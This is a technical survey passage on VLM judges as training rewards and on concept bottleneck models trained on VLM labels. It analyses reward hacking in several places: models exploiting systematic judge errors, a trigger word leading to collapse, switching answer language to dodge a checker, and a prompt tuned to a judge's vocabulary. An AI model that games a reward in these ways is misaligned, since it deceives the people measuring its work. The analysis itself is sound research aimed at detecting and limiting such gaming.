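$$\nabla_\theta\, s(\hat{x}) = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}}\, s(\hat{x})$$

The score could be the vision-language model's log-probability for "blonde" after a swap that should turn the hair blonde. The gradient of a single score indicates how every pixel should change, so this method needs fewer judgements than reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites ReFL and DRaFT as methods that train image generators this way. It also cites a hypothesis that direct access to the gradient makes reward hacking easier.

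**Preference pairs.** A VLM that is poor at absolute scores can pick the better of two outputs, and a smaller model can learn to predict its choices. For a chosen output $x_c$ and a rejected one $x_r$, Zhou and colleagues train the score $s$ with the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{s(x_c)-s(x_r)}{T}\right)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how quickly the loss falls as the chosen output's score rises relative to the rejected output's. People made the original choices, but a VLM's choices would fit the same formula. The trained score takes little compute to run and can then serve as a reward. Direct preference optimisation instead trains the generator on the pairs, without a separate score. Either way, a judge with position bias must be run on each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

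**Policy gradient.** Reinforcement learning works with any judge that returns a number, even through a company's interface. The method that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted to image generators produces a group of $G$ outputs for each request, obtains a reward $R_i$ for each, and compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

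Training makes outputs with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, by raising the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the probability of a generation step under the current model with its probability under the model that produced the output. Clipping removes the incentive to change this ratio by more than $\varepsilon$ in one update, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ penalises drifting from the original model. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this procedure, without the penalty, as the generic recipe for such generators.

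The outputs in a group have to differ to be worth comparing. Liu and colleagues used generators that always turn the same starting noise into the same image, so they added fresh noise at every generation step. They also cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10 to save time. A video autoencoder that swaps hair colour between two clips may likewise produce only one result for each pair. If so, it would need noise added to its latent values.

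If all the rewards in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the group provides no signal. Such ties can be common. Hong and colleagues tested rewards on 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible artifacts and the other had none. A score based on an object detector tied on 143 pairs and one from a fine-tuned VLM tied on 149, so with either score, more than 70% of these pairs would provide no signal as groups of two. Their own judge tied on only two pairs. It answers whether an image contains artifacts, and its reward is $p_{\text{no}}/(p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}})$, computed from the probabilities of the two answers.

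Dividing by the standard deviation creates the opposite problem when rewards are nearly equal. Rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the difference of 0.01 is noise in the judge's probabilities, training still reinforces the fourth output as if it were the only success.

### A reward for swapping one factor

None of these papers gives a reward for the task that Barami and colleagues care about, but their evaluation measures suggest one. Take a source clip with brown hair and a donor clip with blonde hair. Encode both, replace the source's numbers at the positions $J_i$ for hair colour with the donor's, and decode the result $\tilde{x}$. The output should have the donor's hair colour, $y'_i$, and the source's value $y_j$ for each other factor. If $p_j(v \mid \tilde{x})$ is the judge's probability that factor $j$ has value $v$, a possible reward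 for a list of $k$ factors is

$$R = p_i(y'_i \mid \tilde{x}) \times \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j(y_j \mid \tilde{x})$$

An output that looks blonde with probability 0.9 and keeps the other factors with an average probability of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying is meant to discourage copying. With eleven factors and a plain average, a model that returned the source clip unchanged could get 10/11, or 0.91. Barami and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in their swap scores, where the terms for the other factors outnumber the term for the chosen one, and they suggest combining the two parts with a weighted geometric mean. A drawback of multiplying is that all the rewards are close to zero if no attempt in a group looks at all blonde.

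The target values $y'_i$ and $y_j$ can come from the tagger's table, and some of the tagger's mistakes would then cancel out. If the VLM calls a black-haired speaker's hair "dark" in both the source and the output, the labels match and the reward correctly counts the hair as unchanged. A mistake that depends on another factor, such as the lighting, wouldn't cancel out when the swap changes that factor.

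The reward also doesn't measure anything outside the list. A swap could alter the speaker's jaw without lowering the reward, so the ordinary reconstruction loss has to stay in the objective. The combination would be one of the hybrid objectives that Barami and colleagues mention. *MARVL* (2026) describes a similar approach in robotics, with rewards of the form $r = r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{vlm}}$, where the task reward is typically 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the VLM's score is often a CLIP similarity, and $w$ sets the balance between them.

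If each output is judged with one question per factor, a training step with $B$ pairs of clips, $G$ outputs per pair and $k$ factors takes $B \times G \times k$ judge calls. For 32 pairs, eight outputs and eleven factors, that is 2,816 calls. Running 600 steps would take about as many calls as tagging all 153,386 training clips. Hong and colleagues trained their image generators for about 3,000 steps, which here would mean 8.4 million calls. At the $4 per 40,000 labels that Lu and Zhong paid to run LLaVA-NeXT, those calls would cost about $850, though a ten-frame clip costs more to process than a single photograph. A server handling 100 calls a second would need almost a day.

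Checking every frame separately, as one of Barami and colleagues' consistency measures does, would multiply the calls by ten. Putting all eleven questions into one prompt would cut the calls to 256 per step, but one answer might influence the next. The gradient route needs only one output per pair, or 352 calls, but each call then includes a backward pass through the judge.

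## When errors slow learning and when they misdirect it

A judge that supplies a training reward will sometimes be wrong. Its errors can either just slow training or misdirect it, depending largely on whether the model being trained can influence when they happen.

Suppose it can't. A video model has to turn brown hair blonde, and the judge approves a successful edit with probability $t$ and a failed one with probability $f$, whatever else the clip looks like. If a share $g$ of the edits succeed, the expected reward is

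$$\mathbb{E}[r] = t\,g + f\,(1-g) = f + (t-f)\,g$$

As long as $t$ is greater than $f$, the reward is highest when every edit succeeds. A judge with $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$ therefore favours the same behaviour as a perfect one. However, telling successful edits from failed ones takes about 43 times as many verdicts with this judge as with one at $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, for the same confidence.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for training that compares each output with the rest of its group, as Flow-GRPO does. In their simplest case, the share $p$ of bad outputs changes at the rate

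$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $t-f$ can change sign, so its sign determines whether the bad outputs die out or take over. Noise affects the speed of training, which needs roughly twice as many steps at $t-f = 0.5$ as with a perfect judge. The result assumes small training steps, at least a few good outputs at the start, no penalty for changing the model, and errors that don't depend on what the output looks like.

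Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model on about 10,000 programming problems and flipping some of the test results at random. With correct results, its success rate on new problems rose from 12.8% to 20.8%. With some results flipped, it reached 18.6% at $t-f = 0.7$, barely changed (13.4%) at zero, and fell to 0.16% at −0.1. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

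Random errors aren't always this mild. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models. In one of them, a Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped, even though $t-f$ is still 0.4 at that rate. A Qwen model trained with 40% flipped still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips.

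### An error that training can seek out

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that $f$ is the same for every kind of failure. For the judge that mistakes brown hair for blonde in warm light, $f$ is high for warmly lit failures and low for the rest, so the average $f$ shifts as training changes the proportion of failures that are warmly lit.

How far training goes depends on how strongly it holds the model to its starting point. A common objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

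$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[s(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

The score $s(x)$ is the judge's average verdict on output $x$. The distance $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the model hasn't changed, and it grows as the model concentrates on outputs that were rare before. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives the optimum that He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use to analyse image generators:

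$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, \exp\left(s(x)/\beta\right)$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. With a small $\beta$, small differences in score change the probabilities a lot, so training optimises the score more strongly.

Suppose the video model initially produces three kinds of edit, in the shares shown in the table's third column. The last three columns give the shares at the optimum for three values of $\beta$.

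| Edit | Mean score | Start | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair turned blonde | 0.90 | 30% | 92% | 83% | 25% |
| Hair still brown, ordinary light | 0.10 | 69% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| Hair still brown, warm light | 0.99 | 1% | 8% | 17% | 75% |
| Average score | | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Moderate optimisation works well here because it removes almost all the ordinary failures, while warmly lit failures are still too rare to matter much. Harder optimisation then undoes the gain, and at $\beta = 0.02$ the model succeeds less often than before training. The average score rises throughout, so watching it would not reveal when the success rate starts to fall.

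The condition that $t$ must exceed $f$ still applies if $f$ is measured on the failures the model currently produces. At the start, $f$ is 0.11. By $\beta \approx 0.14$, where the share of successful edits peaks at 93%, most of the remaining failures are warmly lit and $f$ has risen to 0.90, equal to $t$. Beyond that point, $f$ exceeds $t$. Rad and colleagues also note that both rates may drift during training and that their equation gives only the direction at each moment.

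Making the flaw rarer helps only to a limited extent. The optimum multiplies the ratio of warmly lit failures to successes, initially 1 to 30, by $\exp(0.09/\beta)$ because the failures score 0.09 higher. The failures outnumber the successes once $\beta$ drops below about 0.026. If the failures had started at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the threshold would still be about 0.007. It matters more whether any kind of failure outscores a real success. If warmly lit failures scored 0.90, the same as successes, the ratio would stay at 1 to 30 and the share of successes would approach 97% as $\beta$ approached zero.

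Choosing among finished outputs can exploit the same flaw without training. If the scores are fixed and a user keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ edits, the result is a success 64% of the time with three edits, 88% with ten and only 37% with a hundred. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) computed a similar rise and fall for a set of five possible outputs. In a second version, where the judge overrated a common output, true quality fell from the start.

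These calculations describe the optimum but not how training finds it. If outputs are sampled in groups of eight, an edit that appears in 1% of the model's outputs will appear in only about 8% of groups, and a one-in-a-million edit would probably never appear. Training that follows the judge's gradient may not need to sample such an edit first, because the gradient can point towards warmer light from any clip.

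### Delay, plateau and collapse

The harm from a checker's error can depend on how the model learns to exploit it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With a correct checker, accuracy was 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with an invented result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%.

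Both words earned full marks, so the difference must come from the behaviour that accompanied them. Egashira and colleagues measured this as the average true advantage, before training, of the outputs that contained a given phrase. Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse. Common phrases that went with right answers led to a plateau, because nearly every output soon earned full marks and the rewards no longer favoured further improvement. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers usually died out. A rare flaw is therefore less dangerous than the table suggests if it scores no higher than a correct answer, which was true of these phrases but not of warm light, which scored higher.

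Using a correct checker in one step out of ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### What the penalty can guarantee

In the worked example, a well-chosen $\beta$ solves the problem, but choosing it requires knowing the true success rate. The usual reason for the penalty is also weaker for a zero-shot judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model trained on the starting model's outputs should stay accurate near them. A general VLM was not trained on the video model's outputs, so it could be less accurate on the starting model's blurry clips than on the sharp ones that training is meant to produce.

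A strong penalty also limits learning, which makes random errors more harmful. With $t = 0.6$, $f = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, 76% of edits are successful at the optimum, compared with almost 100% under a perfect judge. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.02 closes this gap, but the warm-light error dominated at that setting. Getting the same result from a noisy judge therefore requires harder optimisation, which exposes the judge's systematic errors.

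Very small values of $\beta$ can reduce variety even with a perfect judge. The formula leaves the proportions among equally good outputs unchanged, but a real model may be unable to represent that distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training then tends towards a few valid outputs, such as a single shade of blonde.

Several theoretical results relate the possible damage to the distance from the starting model:

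- Wahi gives a general bound. If the judge's error on any output lies within a range of width $M$, the gap between average score and average true quality can change by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. In the worked example, $M$ is 1.09. Keeping the change below 0.1 would require a distance of at most 0.017, and within that distance the share of successful edits could rise only from 30% to about 39%.
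- *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) guarantees an improvement that grows with the correlation between the judge and the truth, minus a term that grows with distance. The correlation has to be very high to help. Across the starting model's edits in the example it is already 0.97.
- *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error. If extreme errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a model can earn an arbitrarily high score despite the penalty with almost no gain in quality. If they are rarer and independent of quality, optimisation does raise quality. A probability of "yes" can't have arbitrarily large errors, but errors like the warm-light one aren't independent of quality.

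Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far to optimize against a judge that has learned from $M$ comparisons. They model the outputs' true qualities as independent draws from a bell curve and prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $K$ is the permitted distance. So $K$ should grow with $\log M$, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a large reward model, standing in for people, both supplied the comparisons and defined the true qualities. But if the comparisons come from a VLM with a systematic error, a smaller judge trained on more of them will learn the error more precisely.

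*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that the penalty for moving away from the starting model may do little more than limit how far the model moves. In its experiment, the penalty gave no measurable improvement in true reward at a given distance. If so, stopping training earlier would work as well, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in true reward. He et al. instead apply the penalty only to images whose scores are suspiciously high compared with those from other scoring models.

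### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

If the scores in the example are approval probabilities, the judge is 89% accurate on the starting model's edits and 23% accurate on those of the model trained at $\beta = 0.02$. A second judge with the same $t$ and average $f$, but with false approvals spread evenly over all failures, would raise the success rate to almost 100% at the same $\beta$. Any accuracy figure measured before training would be the same for both judges.

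A checker with a lower error rate can produce less accurate models. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one, then narrowed it to accept only those on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up less accurate, apparently because the one-sided errors pushed them towards overestimates or underestimates.

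Even a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can teach arbitrarily slowly if its scores hardly differ, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A judge that gave every success 0.51 and every failure 0.50 would rank them perfectly, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it would raise the share of successes only from 30% to 32%, while the flawed judge in the table raises it to 92%. The spread of scores also depends on the model being trained, so the best judge for one model may be a poor one for another.

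People often say that false positives do more harm than false negatives, and Rad and colleagues found some support for this when errors are random. At $t-f = 0.3$, success reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. Their equation suggests that which kind does more harm depends on the stage of training. While most outputs are bad, false approvals greatly outnumber correct ones, and at the success rate where these runs started, learning should be more than twice as fast with false negatives. The two kinds are equally harmful when half the outputs are good, and after that false positives do less harm.

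The case is stronger for systematic errors, because a model can earn reward by triggering a false positive but has to avoid a false negative. In one of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic almost as usual. The error only delayed learning if the answer's language doesn't matter. If a judge failed to recognise blonde hair in dim clips, the video model might learn to brighten them, an unwanted change to another factor. If the judge rejects every output for some request, the model can't learn anything from that request.

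Gupta and Joshi report that judges built on language models lean towards accepting answers. One approved 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In an extreme case, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the Davidsonian questions whose answer was "no", which leaves $t-f$ at no more than 0.2. The rates can also worsen as the model being judged improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge working without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's errors but only 17% of a strong one's.

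### One judge for training and testing

Someone who used the judge to compare the trained models in the table would choose the one at $\beta = 0.02$, which has an average score of 0.97 and a success rate of 25%.

Testing on new clips doesn't solve this, because the warm-light trick works just as well on clips the model has never received. Wahi distinguishes independent inputs, which show whether a model has memorised its training cases, from independent evaluators, which show whether it has adapted to one judge. In a working system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

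A second judge helps if it doesn't share the error. If it scored warmly lit failures at 0.3 and everything else as the first judge does, the model at $\beta = 0.1$ would average 0.85 and the one at $\beta = 0.02$ only 0.45. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw such a split when they trained an image generator on CLIP's score alone. That score rose by 7% while two scores based on human preferences fell. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Repairing the judge and training again isn't a complete solution either. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that models and judges that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots.

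Human labels on the trained model's own outputs avoid the shared errors, and fifty labels per model would easily separate a success rate of 92% from one of 25%. But if researchers keep using the same fifty clips to choose $\beta$ or decide when to stop, those labels become part of the training process, so Wahi recommends keeping a final set that is never used during development.

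## Training on the labels: concept bottleneck models

Researchers have trained many concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on a VLM's labels for semantic factors. A CBM is an image classifier that first scores an image for named concepts, such as "eyeglasses" or "grey hair", and then predicts the image's class from those scores alone. A concept is usually a yes-or-no property, so a hair-colour factor with eight values becomes eight concepts. Often people had labelled the same images too, so researchers can check what the CBMs learned.

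An extractor $f$ maps the image $x$ to $k$ concept scores, and a simple layer $g$, usually linear, maps the scores to a class $y$. Each has its own cross-entropy loss, averaged over the concepts for $f$. Training commonly fits $f$ to the concept labels first, then fits $g$ to the classes with $f$ fixed. The first step uses the simplest of the five routes for VLM feedback, in which the labels are the targets.

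The bottleneck is meant to make the classifier understandable. A user can see which concepts contributed most to a prediction and correct a wrong score to improve the prediction. Both uses require the score for a concept such as "eyeglasses" to depend on eyeglasses and not on something else in the picture.

### Three annotators on shapes, faces and birds

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested what happens when VLMs supply the concept labels. They used three collections that already had reference labels:

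- 3D Shapes has 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes. The class is whether the image contains a red pill-shaped object.
- CelebA has 39 concepts, such as "smiling" and "wearing necktie". The class is the celebrity's gender.
- CUB, a collection of bird photographs, has 112 concepts, such as beak shape and wing colour. The class is one of 200 species.

CLIP scored the similarity between each image and the name of each concept. Grounding DINO, a text-guided detector like OWLv2, marked each concept as present or absent. LLaVA-Phi3, a small generative VLM, answered a yes-or-no question about each concept. The table compares their labels with the reference labels. Precision falls when an annotator marks concepts that are absent, and recall falls when it misses concepts that are present.

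| Annotator | Shapes, precision / recall | Faces, precision / recall | Birds, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Each image of shapes has five of the 42 concepts (a floor colour, a wall colour, and the colour, size and shape of the object). Marking five at random would give a precision and recall of about 0.12, so LLaVA-Phi3's labels were close to worthless on these images. For faces, the figures appear to be averages over "yes" and "no" answers. If so, an annotator that always answered "no" would have a recall of 0.5, and Grounding DINO's 0.54 is hardly better.

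CLIP's figures are slightly inflated because Debole and colleagues used some of the reference labels to fit each concept's cut-off for converting similarities into yes-or-no labels.

They suspect that the annotators did badly on shapes because computer-rendered scenes differ from the images the VLMs trained on. The vocabulary probably also made the task harder. It includes "azure floor" and distinguishes a "slightly big object" from a "big object", a distinction that a person would find hard to make without seeing the whole range of sizes.

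### Correct classes from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on these labels. Two existing designs, LaBo and LF-CBM, use CLIP's similarities, and a third, VLG-CBM, uses Grounding DINO. They added their own baseline, trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers. The table gives the results for faces. F1 combines precision and recall, and concept AUC measures how well the concept scores separate images with a concept from images without it.

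| Model | Source of concept labels | Class F1 | Concept AUC | Disentanglement | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | people | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Baseline | LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

All four models trained on VLM labels predicted gender at least as well as the standard CBM, but their concepts were much worse. The class predictions alone would have suggested that the VLM labels were an adequate or even better replacement. Similarly, on shapes, LF-CBM found the red pill with an F1 of 0.96, but its concept AUC was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the standard CBM.

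The comparison somewhat favours the standard CBM, because its training labels and the test labels came from the same source. If CelebA's annotators applied "goatee" too freely, a model trained on their labels could learn to do the same and score higher for it. This can't explain the gap on shapes, where the labels came from the program that drew the images.

Training didn't average out the annotators' mistakes. Debole and colleagues also calculated the AUC of the raw labels. On birds it was 0.98 for Grounding DINO and 0.74 for LLaVA-Phi3, while the models trained on those labels reached 0.79 and 0.43. On faces, Grounding DINO's labels had an AUC of 0.48 and the resulting model 0.32. The models built on CLIP's similarities scored about the same as the similarities themselves. Some of the loss comes from the extractor, since even the reference labels for birds produced a model with an AUC of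 0.91.

Better labels produced better concepts. Grounding DINO's labels for birds, the best VLM labels in the study, led to a disentanglement score of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for the human reference labels and 0.18 to 0.27 for the other VLM labels. The study doesn't include a CBM trained without concept labels, so it doesn't show how much VLM labels improve on having none.

### Why the AUC values are so low

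Debole and colleagues define their AUC as the area under the ROC curve, the measure Kabra and colleagues used for GELDA's labels, so uninformative scores would give 0.5. The 0.32 reported for VLG-CBM would then mean that its scores tend to rank faces in the wrong order, and reversing them would give 0.68. It is hard to see why training on labels slightly better than chance would have this effect.

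*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports much higher values for the same model types on the same collections. For faces, the ROC area is 0.93 with human labels and 0.62 to 0.68 for LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM. The class F1 and disentanglement scores are almost the same as in the earlier paper, so the models themselves probably changed little.

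The earlier values may be areas under a precision-recall curve. For uninformative scores, that area would be about equal to the share of images that have the concept, which averages 14% for shapes, 22% for faces and 20% for birds. All the earlier values are above these baselines. For yes-or-no labels, the ROC area equals the average of the recall for "yes" and the recall for "no". LLaVA-Phi3's raw labels for faces had an average recall of 0.67, but its reported AUC was 0.54, which suggests that the AUC is not an ROC area. Neither paper mentions a different measure, so this explanation is an inference.

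Both measures support the main finding that concepts learned from VLM labels are clearly worse than those learned from human labels. But the later values for faces are better than chance, so the models learned something about the concepts from the VLM labels. Even in the later paper, LF-CBM has a ROC area of only 0.45 on birds, which remains unexplained.

### Leakage and entanglement

A concept score leaks if it contains information that helps predict the class but isn't about the concept. Suppose the score for "rosy cheeks" averages 0.23 for women and 0.21 for men, regardless of how rosy their cheeks are. A linear layer can put a large weight on this small difference and predict gender correctly. For a woman, the model's explanation would falsely attribute the prediction to rosy cheeks. If a user saw that her cheeks were pale and lowered the score, the predicted gender might change to male.

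To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their reference labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They train one simple classifier on the model's scores for the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the reference labels for the same concepts. The classifier trained on scores should not do better than the one trained on the true values. If $F(\ell)$ and $F^*(\ell)$ are their respective F1 scores, leakage is the average advantage, scaled so that its maximum is 1:

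$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\left(F(\ell)-F^*(\ell),\,0\right)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left(1-F^*(\ell)\right)}$$

In a simulation with 16 concepts, the leakage measure was at most 0.02 when the scores were random or merely noisy, and between 0.58 and 0.96 when the researchers added class information to them. A low value can also mean that the model predicts the class badly, which leaves little advantage to measure. LaBo's leakage on birds was 0.01, for example, but its class F1 was only 0.27.

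Entanglement means that a concept score carries information about other concepts, such as a score for "bangs" that changes with hair colour. The disentanglement score comes from predicting each true concept from the learned scores. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of learned concept $i$'s usefulness that goes to predicting true concept $j$, its score is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}$$

A learned concept scores 1 if it is informative about only one true concept and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them. VLG-CBM averages 0.21 on faces, the score a model would get if each learned concept were equally informative about 18 of the 39 true concepts. The standard CBM's 0.74 corresponds to between two and three true concepts.

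Leakage and entanglement can occur separately. A score for "blurry" might reflect a photographic style that is more common in pictures of men, which would be leakage without mixing of concepts.

The structure of some CBMs makes it easy to predict the class from poor concepts. LaBo computes its concept scores as $c = Tz$, where $z$ is CLIP's embedding of the image and each row of $T$ is the embedding of a concept's name. Up to a rescaling of the scores, its class prediction is

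$$Wc = (WT)\,z$$

This is a linear classifier on CLIP's embedding, restricted to combinations of the 39 rows of $T$. If gender is easy to read from the embedding, a suitable $W$ probably exists whatever the 39 concepts are. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls this the linearity problem and adds a non-linear layer between the concepts and the classifier, so that class accuracy depends more on how relevant the concepts are.

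A simpler explanation for the leakage in LLaVA-Phi3's labels may be the prompt, which told the VLM the class of the image before asking whether a concept was present (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025, preprint). For faces, the class was the person's gender. A VLM told that the picture shows a man may answer "no" to lipstick without relying much on the picture, and a model trained on such answers would learn to use gender as evidence for lipstick. This would be consistent with the leakage of 0.99, but the study has no comparison with a prompt that leaves out the class. A tagger for unlabelled videos would not have this problem, because there is no class to include in the prompt.

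Human labels don't prevent leakage either. The standard CBM had a leakage of 0.41 on faces, and Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues found a similar problem in the usual labels for birds (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, 2026). CBM researchers normally give every photograph of a species the same 112 labels, chosen by majority vote, so a bird photographed from behind still has a label for its breast colour. These labels agree with the annotations of the individual photographs in only about 82% of cases.

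A model can therefore match the species-wide labels much better than 82% only by recognising the species and predicting its typical features. Debole and colleagues appear to have used those labels, since they use 112 concepts. If so, Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90 are too high to come only from what each photograph shows, and information about the species probably entered its labels somehow. In that case, the bird figures are weak evidence that a VLM can label fine details reliably.

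Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the true annotations of individual photographs, and the best identified the species 37.5% of the time. Reported accuracies for widely used CBMs exceed 70%. Noise in the annotations may explain part of this difference, but most of the extra class information seems to come from outside the relevant part of the bird. When each concept score could use only a small patch of the image, the accuracy of a classifier predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, models trained on the species-wide labels often used the head as evidence about the wings, body and tail.

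### Replacing the labels of 340 images

*Concepts Worth Having* proposes a remedy called VH-CBM, which combines a VLM with a small number of human labels. People label the concepts for some images, and a Gaussian process spreads those labels to the remaining images according to how close they are in the VLM's embedding space. For images with embeddings $z$ and $z'$, the influence of one on the other depends on

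$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

Training sets the scale $\alpha$ and the length $\rho$. This similarity is 61% of its maximum at a distance of $\rho$ and about 1% at $3\rho$. An image far from every labelled one therefore gets an uncertain prediction. The method uses this uncertainty to decide which concepts people should label next.

The experiments started with 40 labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340, or 0.71% of the training images for shapes. The table shows the F1 of the learned concepts. The skin lesions are a fourth collection, with seven types of lesion as the concepts.

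| Collection | Best model with VLM labels | CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 images | CBM, all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

On shapes, VH-CBM reached a concept F1 of 0.91, compared with at most 0.57 for models trained on VLM labels. But an ordinary CBM trained on only the 340 human-labelled images that VH-CBM used reached 0.77, so human labels for fewer than 1% of the images gave better results than VLM labels for all of them. VLM labels did better than the 340 human-labelled images only on birds, where information about the species may have helped the annotator.

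VH-CBM discards the VLM's zero-shot labels and keeps only the embeddings. These don't have to come from a VLM, because DINOv3, an image encoder that doesn't match images with text, did about as well as CLIP on shapes (0.89) and better on birds (0.89). A VLM's embedding space can thus be well organised even when its answers are poor, as Shahgir and colleagues also found.

The choice of which images to label mattered little, since picking them at random still gave 0.89 on shapes. On faces and skin lesions, a linear classifier on DINOv3's embeddings did as well as the Gaussian process or better with the same number of labels.

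VH-CBM's calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04 on all four collections, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the models trained on VLM labels. The measure sorts the predictions by score, keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and scores, and divides the range of that total by the number of predictions. The comparison is slightly unfair to the other models, because LaBo's scores are similarities that were not designed as probabilities, and even the CBM with all the human labels for shapes had an error of 0.38, although it was almost always right. But usable probabilities help with training, because a model can give less weight to labels that are likely to be wrong.

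Labeling 340 face images for 39 concepts each requires 13,260 human answers, which would cost about $180 to $800 at the commercial rates that Lu and Zhong found.

### The GPT-4o rankings and newer annotators

The labels for shapes were useless, but Barami and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels nearly preserved the ranking of six models on similar images. These results don't necessarily conflict, because GPT-4o is far more capable than LLaVA-Phi3 and chose one value per factor from a list, while LLaVA-Phi3 answered a separate question about each value. The answer format alone can't explain the difference, because Debole and colleagues also evaluated CLIP by its best match within each group of values, and its precision was still only 0.32.

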